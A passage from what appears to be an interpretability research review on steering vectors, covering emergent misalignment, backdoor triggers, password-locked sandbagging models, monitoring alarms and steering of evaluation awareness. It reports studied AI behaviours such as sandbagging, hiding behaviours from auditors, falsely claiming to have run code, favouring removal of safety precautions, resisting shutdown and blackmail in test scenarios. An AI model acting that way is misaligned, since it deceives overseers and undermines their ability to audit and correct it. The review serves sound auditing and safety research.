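The second term rises when the model's answers on other subjects change. With a large λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. This worked for a single steering vector and for two sizes of adapter. With a smaller λ, the model sometimes passed the general test at first but failed it when the researchers scaled up what it had learned, because it had learned the general behaviour too weakly to show in the first test.

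They then compared the general and narrow solutions in three ways. For *efficiency*, they rescaled each solution to different norms and measured its loss on the medical training data. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller norm. For *stability*, they mixed each solution x with noise y at right angles to it:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

For any ε, the narrow solution's loss rose more. When they removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, both the vectors and the adapters drifted back to the general solution.

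In a discussion of the results, one of the researchers suggested why a model does better on medical examples by becoming worse at everything. On this account, the narrow solution needs a kind of test for whether a question is medical, and the test's mistakes raise the loss. Suppose the general solution gives every target token a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. The narrow one gives 0.9 to nine tokens in ten but only 0.001 to the tenth, where its test fails. Its average probability is higher, at 0.81, but so is its loss, at 0.79, because a few very low probabilities raise the average loss a lot. Another commenter objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions, so the test should seldom fail. The researchers hadn't yet measured the errors token by token.

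A fixed vector can contain such a test, though this narrow solution is apparently harder to learn than an unconditional change. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a vector to make Gemma choose risky options only when a trigger was present, and it was almost perfectly accurate on new examples of the same kind. The vector seems to work by changing which earlier tokens the last token attends to, since restoring the original attention queries removed the effect.

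Efficiency and stability help to explain why training chooses the general solution once the model has a direction for it, but they don't explain why the model has that direction, as Soligo and colleagues acknowledge. They also don't show that an efficient and stable direction must be a concept. In the rhyming example, where rhyme = x₂ + 10x₃, the x₃ direction does better on both measures even though no text ever uses it. It is more efficient because a push of 0.5 on x₃ raises the rhyme score as much as a push of 5 on x₂. It is more stable because, with ε = 0.6, noise on x₂ can change the score of the x₃ vector by only 0.3, while noise on x₃ can change the score of the x₂ vector by 30.

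Soligo and colleagues also found that the general solution changed the model's output about twice as much as the narrow one did, even on medical questions. They suggest that misalignment may lie along a direction that affects later layers unusually strongly, much as Mack's high-impact principle would predict. The rhyming example counts against that inference too.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for less harmful solutions without adding a penalty, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No run produced clearly less general misalignment at a similar or lower training loss. This is consistent with the idea that the general solution is the default, at least for this model and dataset.

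### How general the general direction is

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides better evidence that training uses an existing concept. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same replies twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. Because the replies were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description. Nadaf extracted four directions from these differences in each of four subjects, and the sets overlapped by 51%, compared with 0.08% for random sets.

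When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on a harmful dataset, the rate of misaligned answers to general questions fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The model therefore had directions for recklessness before any harmful training, and they can produce general misalignment. But removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that general misalignment can be separated from that behaviour.

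Other results suggest there is no single direction for misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on several harmful datasets and extracted a misalignment direction from each.

| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
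| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The directions were similar when the datasets had a similar format, and much less similar when one dataset was advice and the other code. Dunefsky's vectors show the same pattern, with low cosine similarity between the vectors for the hostile sentence and those for the code. Removing the insecure-code model's direction from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice made misalignment worse. If both models had used the same direction, removing it should have reduced misalignment.

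Li and colleagues also found that misalignment was strongest on prompts whose activations before fine-tuning were close to those of the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. They calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hide much of the variation between individual prompts. Changing only the format of the training data, from advice to code or the reverse, cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity to response length, which largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once.

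So a vector can generalise far beyond its training example and still depend on that example's format. "Misalignment" may be too broad a name for what it has learned, just as "Minecraft" and "Dungeons & Dragons" were approximate names for Mack's vectors.

### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning instead rewards a general ability, without specifying any text. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained vectors, starting from zero, to make two models better at mathematics. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and a program checks the answers. Training weights each attempt by its reward minus the average reward, making attempts that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has a weight of 0.75 and each wrong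 one a weight of −0.25.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests when the models generated answers with some randomness.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| One vector, last layer | 29.4% | 14.7% |
| One vector, second-to-last layer | 36.9% | 20.1% |
| One vector, best layer | 40.1% | 24.7% |
| A vector at every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
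| All weights | 43.8% | 26.4% |

Some of this gain probably comes from making the model more confident. Always choosing the most likely token, without any vector, raises accuracy to 24.8% for Qwen and 21.5% for Llama. The best single vector adds 19 points on top of that for Qwen, but only about 5 for Llama.

Training rewarded mathematical ability, but the vector it produced in the last layer had a very narrow effect. Sinii and colleagues compared Qwen's vector with the directions that the model's final step uses for each token, and the closest match was "To". The vector mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. For Llama, the equivalent word was "Step". A good opening evidently leads the model into a better solution, so the vector can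 raise accuracy without representing reasoning.

To analyse the second-to-last layer, they added the vector to only some parts of the remaining layer. Adding it after the attention step kept more than half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama, so much of the effect goes through the MLP or directly to the output. Qwen's vector again promoted "To", but also words for working through a problem, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and symbols that start a new line or a comment in code. It left Qwen's attention patterns mostly unchanged. Cheng and colleagues found much the same for refusal vectors, which lost only about 9% of their effect when the researchers held all attention patterns fixed. The vector with the trigger did depend on attention, presumably because it had to respond to a particular earlier token.

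Vectors in earlier layers are harder to explain. Sinii and colleagues found that by the time an early vector's effect reaches a distant layer, it is nearly at right angles to the vector trained there, so the early vector does not simply turn into the later one. But in Qwen, the average effects on the final state were similar for vectors in every layer except the last, with cosines of at least 0.75.

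They also checked whether several directions at the same layer would work equally well. At layers 14 and 15 of Qwen, they trained two more vectors orthogonal to the original and to each other. Neither matched the original, and the second did worse than the first. The 800 orthogonal code vectors did work, but they were much longer than the original code vector and only had to reproduce one later state. The earlier attempt to copy a reasoning vector had also failed. Solving varied problems correctly may be harder to induce than writing rough code, so fewer directions may work.

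## Whether a vector can be read without watching the steered model

Sinii and colleagues could read their last-layer vector from its numbers because only the model's final step lay between it and the output. Researchers add most steering vectors much earlier, and many layers transform them before the model produces a word. To read these vectors, researchers need a tool that connects directions with concepts, and for several years the obvious choice was the SAE.

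### Why sparse autoencoders misread steering vectors

For each entry in its dictionary, an SAE calculates roughly

strength = max(0, e · h + b)

where h is an activation, e is the direction that the entry responds to, and b is a bias, a fixed number learned in training. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, put a steering vector in place of h. It was a contrastive vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to be corrected, in a version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. The SAE gave almost the same result for this vector as for a vector of zeros. The strongest entry scored 95 for the steering vector and 89 for the zeros, and four of the top five entries were the same.

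The biases caused this. A steering vector is much shorter than an ordinary activation, so the biases outweigh the products e · v. Lengthening the vector doesn't help, because ordinary activations contain components that are present whatever the text, and the SAE learned biases that cancel them. For the strongest entry, ordinary activations give a large negative e · h, which a bias of 86 brings back to about zero. In a contrastive vector, subtraction removes the shared components, so nothing offsets the bias. Mayne and colleagues tested only contrastive vectors, but optimised vectors probably have the same problem, since optimisation doesn't select for the shared components.

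The other problem is that an SAE's strengths can't be negative, while a steering vector can work by weakening something. Of the entries active on either side of the corrigibility pairs, 51.2% were stronger on the negative side. The SAE gives such entries a strength of zero, as if they had nothing to do with the vector.

An SAE can also assign a positive strength to the wrong entry. Suppose a dictionary has an entry for formal language, (1, 0), and one for pirate slang, (−0.8, 0.6). The vector v = (−2, 0) only makes text less formal. Its product with the first entry is −2 and its product with the second is 1.6. Strengths can't be negative, so if we ignore the biases, the SAE gives formality a strength of 0 and pirate slang a strength of 1.6. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the vector adds pirate slang. Mayne and colleagues found this problem with a corrigibility vector. The vector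 pointed away from an entry that was active on the negative prompts, but the SAE assigned a positive strength to a different entry, which had a cosine of −0.82 with the first and was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

An SAE would probably also misread the vector that seemed to add a character to the conversation but may mostly have suppressed alliteration, because it would give alliteration a strength of zero, however large the part that suppressed it was.

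Mayne and colleagues suggest running the SAE on the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting one set of feature strengths from the other. The SAE would then process only ordinary activations, and the differences could be negative. But an unsupervised vector doesn't come with pairs of texts. The nearest equivalent would be to compare feature strengths with and without steering, and if the steered activations are off-manifold, the SAE would again be processing inputs unlike its training data.

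### Splitting a vector into parts

Another solution is to train a new SAE on differences between activations. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, took each activation from a set of positive texts and subtracted the most similar activation from the negative texts. They then trained an SAE with only 16 entries on these differences. An entry can represent "less formal" as easily as "more formal", so the ban on negative strengths matters less.

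The researchers used this method to split a vector that contrasted answers to biomedical questions with answers to general instructions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the parts included ones for cell signalling, medical treatments, research findings and diseases. But the researchers named these parts by steering the model with each one and asking a language model what had changed, so the method can split a vector but doesn't show what the parts mean.

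The parts had more consistent effects than the whole vector. A language model labelled the main change in each of 128 steered answers, and Hiramatsu and colleagues measured how similar the labels were. In one layer of Qwen, the average similarity was 0.21 for the whole biomedical vector and 0.33 for its parts. The parts also scored higher in six of the other seven combinations of dataset, model and layer. In the exception, the whole vector was already mostly about cyberattacks. The averages for the parts cover only the two to seven that remained after other language models had removed unclear, irrelevant and repetitive ones. The same filter raised the scores of randomly chosen differences too, though usually by less.

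Splitting a vector into parts can reveal effects that its label doesn't describe. A vector contrasting unsafe answers with safe ones contained parts that made models reject requests. Adding the whole vector barely raised the models' scores on a benchmark of harmful answers. Removing one of these parts from the vector raised the score from 0.06 to 0.35 in one of four settings and had much smaller effects in the others.

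The method needs to learn from thousands of differences, and a single optimised vector doesn't provide any. The hundreds of vectors from one run of deep causal transcoding might substitute for them, but Hiramatsu and colleagues used only contrastive data.

### Language models that read directions

More recent tools train one language model to interpret another. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write text that activates a given direction in the original model. They call it a MAEM, short for maximally-activating example metamodel. It receives the direction v as an addition to its own residual stream, writes a text x, and gets the score

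s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

where hₜ(x) is the activation at token t in layer 42 when the original model reads x without steering. If the tokens of a short text have cosines of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 with v, the text scores 0.6.

The MAEM first trains on 8 million pairs of a direction and a text. Half of the directions are activations, paired with the text that produced them, and half come from an SAE, paired with the passages that activate them most. Then, in reinforcement learning, the MAEM writes eight texts for each direction, the original model processes them, and training makes the high-scoring texts more likely. Nobody has to label the directions, so the method can train on any direction. Anyone can also check a text afterwards by running the original model on it.

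A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) produces a description instead of an example. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the rebuilding model is a copy of the original model, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a simple learned formula turns its last activation into the reconstruction. In the version described in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), both models first train on supervised examples. The describing model then gets a higher reward when the reconstruction has a smaller squared error.

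De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested both readers on steering vectors, which the MAEM had not been trained on. They made contrastive vectors for 334 concepts, each from 48 texts with the concept and 48 without. They also trained BiPO vectors for 119 behaviours and traits, such as narcissism and resisting shutdown. They gave a judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, eight texts from each method and had it choose the concept from ten descriptions, so chance accuracy was 10%.

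| Method | What the judge saw | Contrastive vectors | BiPO vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAEM | Texts written to activate the vector | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| NLA | Descriptions of the vector | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Jacobian lens | A summary of the ten tokens the lens links to the vector | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Corpus search | The passages that best match the vector in 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4% | 51.3% |
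| Steered model | Text the model wrote with the vector added | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Labelled texts | New examples of the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |

The judge did about as well with the two trained readers as with the steered model's own text, and did better with the readers for the contrastive vectors. The comparison slightly favours the readers for two reasons. The steered model started from an empty prompt, and about a fifth of its texts with BiPO vectors were broken or repetitive. Steering it on real questions might have made the behaviours clearer.

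The BiPO result matters most here because a gradient search found those vectors. If they worked only through pathways that ordinary text never activates, a reader trained on ordinary activations and SAE directions should have had little information to use. However, accuracy varied widely between vectors. The judge was right on all eight sets of MAEM texts for 93 of the 119 vectors, so the average implies that it was right only about a quarter of the time for the other 26.

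### What choosing from ten descriptions leaves out

The list made the judge's task much easier than naming a vector from scratch. One BiPO vector made the model favour removing its safety precautions to be more helpful. In one MAEM text for this vector, Nikola Tesla regretted the limits that the laws of nature place on machines. An NLA description mentioned an article on numerology and optimisation. The judge still chose the right behaviour from all eight sets of texts with each reader, presumably because nothing else on the list fitted better. Someone without the list would have been unlikely to guess it.

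De Schamphelaere and colleagues also built every vector for a concept they already knew. They tested no unsupervised vectors and none trained on a single example. The same test would not work on an unsupervised vector, because there is no known correct description to put on the list. In a similar test, one person could name the vector from the reader's texts alone, and another could check whether that name fits what the steered model writes.

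The contrastive scores in the table cover only concepts in ordinary text. The MAEM scored lower on concepts in code (69.5%) and mathematics (42.1%). The judge scored only 50% in mathematics even with labelled texts, so the test itself was hard. Concepts about form were also difficult. Given a vector for structured lists, the MAEM wrote 64 lists, but the items were about politics, and the judge chose a description that matched the content.

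An NLA's description can single out an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that encoding and decoding worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. A description may identify an activation just by naming the last word of the passage, even if the rest of the description is wrong.

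A method that describes vectors in words can also leave out what a vector suppresses. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave NLAs combinations of activations modelled on word analogies like king − man + woman. The descriptions mostly named the answer to the analogy (here, queen) and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. That is fine for an analogy, but a similar description of a steering vector that mainly suppresses something would miss its main effect. Reading −v as well as v would be an easy precaution.

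### Whether any text activates the direction

The MAEM's texts also give evidence about whether the model uses a direction, because they can show that text alone, without steering, moves the activations along it. A single MAEM text reached an average cosine of 0.76 for ordinary activations that were not in the MAEM's training data, but only 0.05 for random directions. The gap is very large, although the two numbers aren't exactly comparable because the researchers subtracted the average activation only for the ordinary activations.

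Placing an unsupervised vector on this scale would be a good test of the off-manifold objection. If the best text scored no higher for the vector than for a random direction, the vector would look like a direction that text doesn't reach. De Schamphelaere and colleagues report rates of correct identification for steering vectors, not cosines, so their results don't settle this even for the BiPO vectors.

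A correct name for a vector may describe only a small part of it, so the name should come with the cosine between the vector and the direction it names. In the rhyming example, the optimised vector has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the direction in which verse moves the activations. The other 99% of its squared length lies along a direction in which no text moves them. Verse is therefore still the text that activates the vector most, and a sensitive enough reader could correctly name it "rhyme".

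A genuine feature doesn't need a cosine as high as 0.76, because an activation represents many things at once. For example, if a feature contributes a component of length 3 to an activation of length 10, and the rest of the activation is orthogonal to that feature, the cosine is 0.3. A vector's score would be easier to interpret if it were compared with the scores of known features rather than those of whole activations.

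Failing to find a text that activates a feature doesn't prove that none exists. The MAEM failed to activate 6.5% of 512 SAE features in any of its 64 attempts. It failed most often on rare features and those that depend on position. It failed on 29% of features related to lists and tables, but only 0.1% of those related to topics.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues also planted backdoors with small adapters, each of which detects a trigger along one direction and writes the response along another. When they gave the MAEM the detecting direction, 69% of its texts named the trigger if it was a theme, such as Norway or a violin. None did when the trigger was a three-digit code, although the right code set off the backdoor 95% of the time.

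The MAEM did better with the directions for the backdoors' responses. Each response was a short list of related words, and for the backdoors with themed triggers, 85% of the MAEM's texts contained at least one of these words. Gradient training had shaped these directions to produce a fixed output, so they are more like target-trained vectors than contrastive vectors are. The result therefore suggests that a reader can sometimes recover the narrow content of a target-trained vector. It doesn't show whether a reader could distinguish that content from a broader concept, such as hostility, in the same vector.

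A high cosine also doesn't confirm everything that a text mentions. De Schamphelaere and colleagues took an activation from a question about the capital of the world's largest island nation. Seven of the MAEM's eight texts named Indonesia, while the NLA's named Australia or New Zealand. Both sets of texts reached similar cosines, so the score confirmed that the texts matched the activation but not that they named the right country. In the MAEM's texts, the cosine peaked at the word "at" and was close to zero at "Indonesia".

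A direction may combine two unrelated parts, one that text activates and another that changes the output when pushed, as in Makelov and colleagues' tiny network. A MAEM's text can therefore be evidence that the model uses a direction, but someone still has to show that the movement the text causes along it affects the output.

### Prompts that imitate a vector

It is also possible to search for a prompt that has the same effect as the vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* did this with a contrastive vector that makes a model answer in German. The method adds 20 tokens to the end of a question and swaps them one at a time, keeping the swaps that do most to reduce

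L = Σ ‖a − t‖²

Here a is an activation with the extra tokens and no steering, and t is the corresponding activation with steering and no extra tokens. The sum covers four layers and the fixed formatting tokens between the question and the answer.

Suffixes found by a separate search for each of 30 questions made four small models answer in German between 86.7% and 100% of the time. In Gemma 2 2B, the suffixes produced German 86.7% of the time, compared with 90% when the vector itself was added at the same positions. A new steering vector, computed from the activations with and without a suffix, produced German 80% of the time when averaged over the 30 questions and doubled in strength. Text can therefore reproduce most of this vector's effect, although Mishra and colleagues proved that it almost never reproduces the steered activations exactly.

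The suffixes were mostly unreadable. Starting the search from "Please answer in German" instead of a row of x's made almost no difference to the success rate, and the thesis concludes that the search doesn't keep the tokens coherent. Replacing the tokens with arbitrary vectors made the match easier, but converting those vectors to the nearest real tokens gave no German answers.

Rewriting the suffix as fluent text worked better. The thesis trained one suffix on 20 questions and had GPT-5.5 rewrite it halfway through the search, which raised Gemma's success rate on 30 new questions from 73% to 97%. A rewrite at the end is a better test of readability, because no further search can scramble the text. After a final rewrite by GPT-5.5, 70% of Gemma's answers were in German, but after one by a small Llama model, none were. So the tokens kept some of the vector's meaning, but it took a capable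 model to recover it.

A successful suffix is weak evidence that a vector is natural, because the search can choose from about 10¹⁰⁸ suffixes of 20 tokens when the vocabulary has 250,000 tokens. De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran a similar token search as a comparison for the MAEM, and it produced strings about as improbable as random tokens. Such strings may push the model into states that no ordinary writing would produce. The MAEM's texts were slightly more probable than the passages they imitated, and their average cosine with the target activations was 0.75, compared with 0.39 for the token search on the same 64 activations.

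The thesis doesn't test whether suffixes can imitate random vectors of the same length, which is the control that would answer this objection. If those searches got just as close to their targets, the result would only show that suffixes are flexible, and would reveal nothing about the German vector. A suffix can also get closer to a vector without reliably reproducing its behaviour. For a vector that weakens refusals, the search reduced the distance to the target about as much as it did for the German vector, but the behaviour appeared much less often.

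### Detecting a concept and producing it

All these methods are ways to find what a direction detects, or text that resembles it. Adding the direction can have the opposite effect. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied contrastive vectors for the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Some of these vectors separated texts with a concept from texts without it very well, but suppressed the concept when added.

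A vector can detect a trait and still steer the model away from it. In Qwen 2.5 14B, a wealth-seeking text scored higher on one vector than an ordinary text 97% of the time, but adding more of the vector made the model steadily less likely to choose wealth-seeking answers. Similarly, a thermostat's sensor gives a high reading when the room is warm, but forcing the reading up turns the heating off.

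Torop and colleagues found inverted vectors for all 15 combinations of three models and five concepts. They selected the three strongest in each case, 45 in total, so the result shows that inversion happens but not how common it is. They also didn't test vectors in the residual stream, where researchers usually add them.

A check on later heads could often predict the inversion without generating any text. It runs the model with the vector added and tests whether later heads that detect the same concept respond as if the concept were present or absent. It was right for 81% of 90 vectors, half of them inverted. In 27 of 30 experiments, using the check to decide which vectors to reverse improved a method that steers many heads at once.

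The BiPO test is some evidence that a reading can get a vector's sign right. Its ten descriptions were five behaviours and their opposites, and the judge chose the correct side 83.7% of the time, even though BiPO selects a vector for what it does when added and the MAEM looks for text that activates it. The Jacobian lens was less reliable for the vector about removing safety precautions, where it gave words such as "freedom" and "restrictions" that the judge took as support for oversight. An unsupervised search doesn't specify which behaviour adding the vector should produce, so without a check against the steered model, a reading of such a vector could have the right subject but the wrong sign.

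## What each answer means for auditing and for interpretability claims

An auditor may steer a model to find out what it can do or what it would do in ordinary use. Which of the three views is right matters much less for the first question. If a vector makes a model solve hard problems, the model can solve them, even if no text would ever put it in the steered state. But if a vector makes a model threaten a user, the auditor still doesn't know whether the model would do so without the vector.

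### An ability hidden behind a password

Mack's experiment on a password-locked model is the clearest test of whether an unsupervised search can bring out a hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, to imitate a much weaker one when the password was missing. Its accuracy was 65% with the password, 3% without it, and 23% without it but with the best of 512 unsupervised vectors. That vector recovered 20 of the 62 percentage points hidden by the lock, or 32%. With only 100 test problems, the 95% interval around 23% runs from about 16% to 32%, so the true share recovered could be between about 21% and 47%.

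The mathematics must have come from the model, because the vector could carry little of it. A fixed vector is a few thousand numbers, and it pushes every token the same way whatever the problem. The search didn't use correct answers either. Mack used them only to pick the best of the 512 vectors, and a choice among 512 options carries at most 9 bits of information (2⁹ = 512). Nine bits can encode the answers to nine yes-or-no questions, which is far too little to supply 20 more correct answers to new mathematics problems.

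Elicited style is weaker evidence than a right answer to a hard problem. Language models can imitate almost any tone, so a vector that makes a model rude shows only that the model can write rudely. A disturbance could also change the tone by accident, but it would very rarely produce a right answer to a hard problem that way.

Even so, the recovered skill is better evidence about the model than about the vector. The vector might represent mathematical ability, or it might only disrupt the imitation of the weaker model. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging* mentions earlier work that recovered abilities by adding noise to the weights or activations of a model prompted to underperform. Mack doesn't report how well the best of 512 random vectors would have done. If it had also reached 23%, the model would still have the hidden ability, but we would have no reason to think the search had found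 anything special.

Training can recover more of a locked model's accuracy than steering did. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team secretly made some models underperform, again with password locks, and another team tried to identify them. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the underperforming models' full accuracy. Mack's steering method didn't need fewer answers than training, since it used the answers to 32 problems to choose a vector.

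Telling whether a model is hiding anything at all is harder. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly at first, and two once it could fine-tune them. Calling every model harmless would have got three right.

### Listing behaviours and setting alarms

If unsupervised vectors are features, auditors can learn something the model could do from each one that produces a nameable behaviour, including things they hadn't thought to test. Mack argues that a vector is also more useful than a single strange output. One faulty program might be a fluke, but with a vector an auditor can run the steered model on hundreds of programming tasks and see whether it makes the same subtle mistake each time.

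The resulting list of behaviours won't be complete, so an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe. Dunefsky points out in *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* that a search without a target may find behaviours nobody would have looked for but may also miss the one an auditor cares about. Training more vectors can make a miss much less likely. In the backdoor test, 2 of the 100 vectors trained on the base model brought out the love of cheese. If every vector had an independent 2% chance of doing so, a set of 32 would miss the backdoor about half the time, and a set of 512 only about once in 30,000. But extra vectors don't help if the behaviour barely affects the search's score, which may be why Mack never recovered the faulty multiplication.

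Mack also proposes using unsupervised vectors to monitor a model after release. The developer would train a large set of these vectors before release, then compare the model's activations with each one while people used the model. When activations closely matched a vector, auditors would investigate the corresponding behaviour.

An alarm on a steering vector would work only if activations move along the vector when the behaviour arises without steering. In the rhyming example, an alarm on x₃ would never go off when the model wrote verse without steering. Such alarms should work if the feature view is right, but many should fail to go off if the perturbation view is right.

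The alarms would also need a very low rate of false matches. Comparing 512 vectors with every token of a 1,000-token reply takes 512,000 comparisons. If one comparison in 100,000 matched by chance, each reply would set off about five false alarms. To reduce these, a developer could keep only the vectors linked to serious behaviours, or require a match over many tokens. Nobody had shown that the idea worked when Mack described it in 2024, and Mack agreed that it needed testing.

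Anthropic already uses a similar alarm built from SAE features. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that flags reinforcement learning transcripts in which these features are unusually active. This alarm can go off because ordinary text activates the features, but it can't cover the rare features that SAEs miss and that Mack hopes unsupervised vectors will find.

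### False alarms from perturbations

If the vectors are perturbations with no concept behind them, a steered model's misbehaviour is no evidence that the model would misbehave without steering. An audit that treated it as evidence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 5 models in 100 have a hidden harmful behaviour and steering brings it out in 3 of them, but steering also causes similar misbehaviour in 19 of the other 95, which would never misbehave that way in ordinary use. The audit would flag 22 models, and 19 of those would be false alarms.

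One way to check an alarm is to look for an input that produces the same behaviour without steering. When a commenter asked how to distinguish a deliberate backdoor from strange behaviour in unusual states, Mack had only rough ideas. He suggested searching for text that moves the activations at a middle layer towards the vector, which might reveal the backdoor's trigger. He also suggested steering the model from an empty prompt with the sum of two vectors, one that makes it write typical user prompts and one that produces the bad behaviour, so that it might write a prompt containing the trigger. Mack expected the simplest version of this second method to fail, because a vector that produces a behaviour needn't also produce its trigger. Failure to find a trigger doesn't show that an alarm was false, since even De Schamphelaere and colleagues' reader never found the three-digit codes.

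Another check is whether the model already has a tendency towards the behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour but update only a small random share of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour tends to learn it with fewer updated parameters than a model that doesn't. They repeat the training with other models or other behaviours as controls.

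For example, an earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained 5% of an adapter's parameters on each behaviour. This produced 64% of the effect of training the whole adapter for the false claims about code, and none of it for the other two. With the right controls, then, even a behaviour that any model could imitate can provide evidence about a particular model's tendencies.

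This method requires examples of the behaviour, so it can't discover one that nobody has thought of. But auditors could use it after an unsupervised search. If a vector made a model falsely claim to have run code, auditors could write examples of such claims and test whether the unsteered model learned them unusually easily. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often their method raises false alarms or misses a real behaviour.

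### What auditors have used

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, commented on the 2024 post that its core idea seemed sound, but it was a shame the method hadn't seen much use. The method still seems to be little used in late 2026. A few researchers have replicated it, sped it up or used its vectors to test theories about features. But in the best-documented audits from 2025 and 2026, researchers steered models with contrastive vectors or SAE features. Even Kane and colleagues, who include Turner, cite the 2024 method only as related work and don't compare their own method with it.

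*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a set of models with hidden behaviours that they won't admit to. An AI investigator tries to identify each behaviour using various tools, two of which are contrastive vectors. One comes from the difference between prompts that ask for honesty and prompts that ask for deception. The other comes from the difference between answers that start with an opening chosen to draw out the hidden behaviour and answers that start generically. The researchers set each vector's strength by how well it produced confessions on a separate set of tests.

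A vector's label was a poor guide to its usefulness. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports results for two groups of these models based on Llama-3.3-70B. The investigator identified 42–44% of the hidden behaviours without steering, 35–39% with the original honesty vector, and 83–91% with a new honesty vector made from different texts and applied differently.

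Anthropic has used steering to study whether its models behave worse when they are less aware of being tested. Hua writes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that Anthropic's researchers used contrastive vectors and SAE features related to evaluations for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that suppressing this awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperation with harmful instructions.

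Anthropic gives two possible explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests. Or it may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case suppressing that thought removes a safeguard that would still be there in real use. If the second explanation is right, the steering itself would have caused the bad behaviour. The steering also had less effect on the model's unstated awareness of being tested than on what it said, so a steered model that stops mentioning tests may still represent its situation as a test.

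These experiments did include random controls. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes another system card passage, which reports that one vector raised the rate of misaligned behaviour above the rates of unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The other vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects. Steering strength alone is therefore unlikely to explain the increase, but the result doesn't show that reduced awareness of being in a test caused it.

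A team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone. According to an AI-generated news summary, Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, the team also tried contrastive vectors for unrelated subjects. One came from sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf, and it changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness. The model usually resorted to blackmail when steered towards "bottom shelf", but never did when steered towards "top shelf", where it often said it was in a test. The team still thought Anthropic had probably found a real effect.

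If the summary is accurate, random vectors are too weak a control for contrastive ones. This would fit the finding that random directions disturb GPT-2 more when they match the way real activations vary. A better control would be a set of contrastive vectors for unrelated concepts. Steering with concepts that seem related can also have similar effects. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20b with sycophancy features raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with scheming features did. An auditor who tried only the scheming features might have concluded that scheming was specifically linked to evaluation awareness.

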